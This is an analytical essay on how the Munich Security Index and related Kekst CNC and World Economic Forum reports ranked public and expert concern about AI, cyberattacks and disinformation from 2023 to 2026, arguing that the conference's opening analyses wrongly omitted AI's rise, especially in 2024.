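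Bunde and colleagues also list fifteen risks that had risen almost everywhere, including cyberattacks and disinformation. These are the first fifteen risks on the chart of score changes, in the same order. AI was 18th on that chart, so it is not on the list.

The 2023 edition focused mostly on the war in Ukraine. The Munich Security Conference called the war the central driving force behind the rise in perceived risks, and people in five G7 countries ranked Russia as the top risk. The edition left AI and cyberattacks out of its discussion of the results, which was reasonable because the AI score had hardly changed and cyberattacks had fallen slightly in the G7 ranking.

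By the next edition, fear of Russia was easing, which the Munich Security Conference called "a moderation, but not a rupture". It identified mass migration, radical Islamic terrorism and organized crime as the risks that had grown instead. The 2025 edition focused on the major powers and reported that people in the G7 had become far more worried about Russia since 2021, while people in the BICS had become far less worried about China. The 2026 edition focused on the United States, whose risk score in Canada rose by 19 points in a year, the largest increase for any risk in any country.

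All of these explanations point to recent news. According to Digital Watch, Jörn Müller-Quade, who heads a research group on cryptography and security at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, warned that sensational cyber incidents shortly before a survey could inflate the perceived risk. A tariff announcement or a popular new chatbot could have the same effect. If so, part of a sudden rise reflects how much people have recently heard about a risk, and may fade as news coverage declines.

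### AI as a prize for rival states

The index is only one chapter of the *Munich Security Report*. The 2022 and 2024 reports also have chapters on technology, which treat artificial intelligence mainly as something states compete for.

In the 2022 chapter, Randolf Carr writes about fragile supply chains. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had around 90 percent of the world's capacity for making cutting-edge microchips to order, so a conflict over Taiwan could cut off much of the supply. The chapter mentions AI mainly as one of the fields that depend on such chips. It uses no data from the index, and its charts show trade balances, import shares and the risk hurricanes pose to chip factories.

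The technology chapter in the *Munich Security Report 2024* is called "Disconnecting the Gordian Node". In the executive summary, the Munich Security Conference (2024) argues that China, the United States and others want to dominate strategic technologies such as semiconductors and AI, and accept the economic losses of a divided technology sector to do so. The organisers also fear that this rivalry could prevent global rules on AI and data security.

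According to *Global security in 2024* (2024), by the German broadcaster DW, the Munich Security Report treats people's fear of cyberattacks and of the negative consequences of AI as a sign of growing mistrust around the world, and the index results support this reading.

This is plausible for cyberattacks, because somebody has to carry them out. The connection is weak for AI, because the item also covers fears unrelated to other states, such as job loss. The AI item's sharp rise in 2023 is therefore not evidence that countries trusted each other less.

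The conference dealt with AI more directly outside the index. At its February 2024 meeting, twenty technology companies signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. In October, the conference published *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024), an analysis of AI, disinformation and elections. Lack of interest is therefore probably not why the opening analyses leave out AI.

### What Kekst CNC picked out for businesses

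Kekst CNC's 2024 executive summary for the Munich Security Conference drew on the same survey answers as the conference's own analysis. It has six themes: climate change, artificial intelligence (under the title "Robots on the rise"), disinformation, immigration, Islamist terrorism and Russia. All but artificial intelligence and disinformation also appear in the conference's opening analysis.

The difference may come from the intended readers. Kekst CNC wrote for companies that want to understand their customers and employees, and a company about to introduce AI has a practical reason to know whether people fear it. The war in Ukraine was the more obvious subject for a conference on international security.

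Kekst CNC linked disinformation to the elections due in 2024 and said Americans were particularly concerned as their country prepared to vote. The survey can't show that the election caused this concern, and the slight fall in American concern after the vote could be noise.

Two years later, Kekst CNC's 2026 findings for businesses, again based on its work with the Munich Security Conference, were a growing divide between the G7 and the BICS, a generational divide within the G7, and rising trade protectionism. AI was no longer a theme. It ranked four places higher in the G7 than when Kekst CNC gave it its own chapter, but its sudden jump had come two years earlier.

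In the G7, people aged 65 and over worry most about cyberattacks, Russia, disinformation and trade conflicts, whereas 18- to 24-year-olds are more concerned about economic crises, inequality and the environment. A national score can therefore hide large differences between age groups. Kekst CNC doesn't say how concern about AI varies with age, although younger and older people may have quite different experience of it.

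Some of the 2026 business findings go further than the data:

- Kekst CNC describes concern about the environment as moving in opposite directions in the G7 and the BICS. But the Munich Security Conference reports that the share of people who see climate change and extreme weather as imminent has declined in both groups since 2021. What differs is the ranking, because environmental risks still come first in the BICS.
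- In its online summary of the Munich Security Conference results, Kekst CNC calls China a rising source of risk in the G7. China ranked 16th there in November 2025, five places lower than four years earlier.

### Was the silence on AI justified?

One defence of the organisers is that artificial intelligence was still in the middle of the list in the latest poll, and a short analysis can't cover every risk there. The opening analysis of the 2026 edition also doesn't mention a similar case, "Rapid change to my country's culture", which climbed nine places in the G7 between 2021 and 2025, to 19th.

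The United States was the main story of the 2026 edition, although it came 31st of 32 in the G7 ranking, ahead of only the European Union. The Munich Security Conference acknowledges that people in most countries consider many other risks much more serious. The organisers chose the United States because concern about it had risen so quickly, so it is fairer to judge their treatment of AI by how quickly concern about AI has risen than by its rank.

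By that standard, the omission is hardest to defend in 2024, when AI had the second-largest average increase of any risk. The opening analysis names mass migration and organized crime among the growing risks but leaves out AI, which comes before both in the chart of score changes. The organisers did comment on AI in the British and Brazilian profiles.

The following year there was little to report, because the average AI score had barely moved.

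It is harder to judge whether the 2026 edition should have commented on AI's rise. The latest rise in the G7 may not reflect greater concern, but AI's gain over four years was the largest of any risk. The Munich Security Conference had reported this kind of change a year earlier, when it named Russia and Iran as the risks that had risen most in the G7 since 2021. The 2026 edition compares other risks with 2021, including Russia and climate change, so it could reasonably have included AI. It doesn't mention AI's gain, even in the comments beside the seven G7 country profiles.

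Such a comment would have needed to note that much of AI's climb took place before autumn 2023, so it was no longer new by 2026, and that the climb was mainly in the G7. In the BICS, AI gained only five places over the four years, while the United States gained fourteen, trade wars eleven and organized crime nine.

Omitting artificial intelligence from the opening analysis was therefore fair in some years and a mistake in 2024. Together, though, the omissions are misleading, because someone who read only the index's opening analyses from 2023 to 2026 would not learn that artificial intelligence was on the list of risks.

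### How experts rank the same dangers

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, also publishes a yearly ranking of risks. In its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), misinformation and disinformation ranked second among risks for the next two years, cyber insecurity sixth and adverse outcomes of AI 30th. At first sight, experts seem much less worried about AI than the G7 public, who ranked it 17th.

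The two surveys differ too much for that conclusion:

| | Munich Security Index | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 1,000 members of the public in each country | More than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations |
| Danger to | The respondent's own country | The world |
| What counts | Overall risk, trajectory, severity, imminence and preparedness | Severity |
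| Time | One score for all periods | Separate rankings for two and ten years |
| AI risk | "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |
| False information | Only campaigns "from enemies" | Misinformation and disinformation from any source |

The time periods matter most, because the World Economic Forum's experts expected most of the serious damage from AI to come after 2028. They ranked adverse outcomes of AI fifth over a ten-year period.

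The Munich index can't separate these two judgements because it combines severity and imminence in one score. AI's place in the middle of the list may reflect moderate worry about the present, great worry about the future, or a mixture of both. Separate rankings of risks over two and ten years would help distinguish these possibilities.

The surveys all rank AI well below cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, but this is only slightly reassuring because the three risks overlap.

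### After the latest poll

Polling for the 2026 edition ended on 25 November 2025, so the index contains no reactions to the AI incidents and political disputes of 2026. The first came before the edition was published, when Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced an investigation into the social network X on 12 January 2026. It did so after reports that people had used X's AI chatbot, Grok, to create and share sexualised images of real people, including children.

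A case like this could raise concern about AI in the United Kingdom, where the score had already jumped in 2023. It would hardly affect the scores for cyberattacks or disinformation, since it involved no network break-in or enemy campaign. The 2026 edition cannot show the effect of the case, even though the organisers published that edition a month later.

If the organisers keep to their usual schedule, the first results to reflect the events of 2026 will come out in February 2027.
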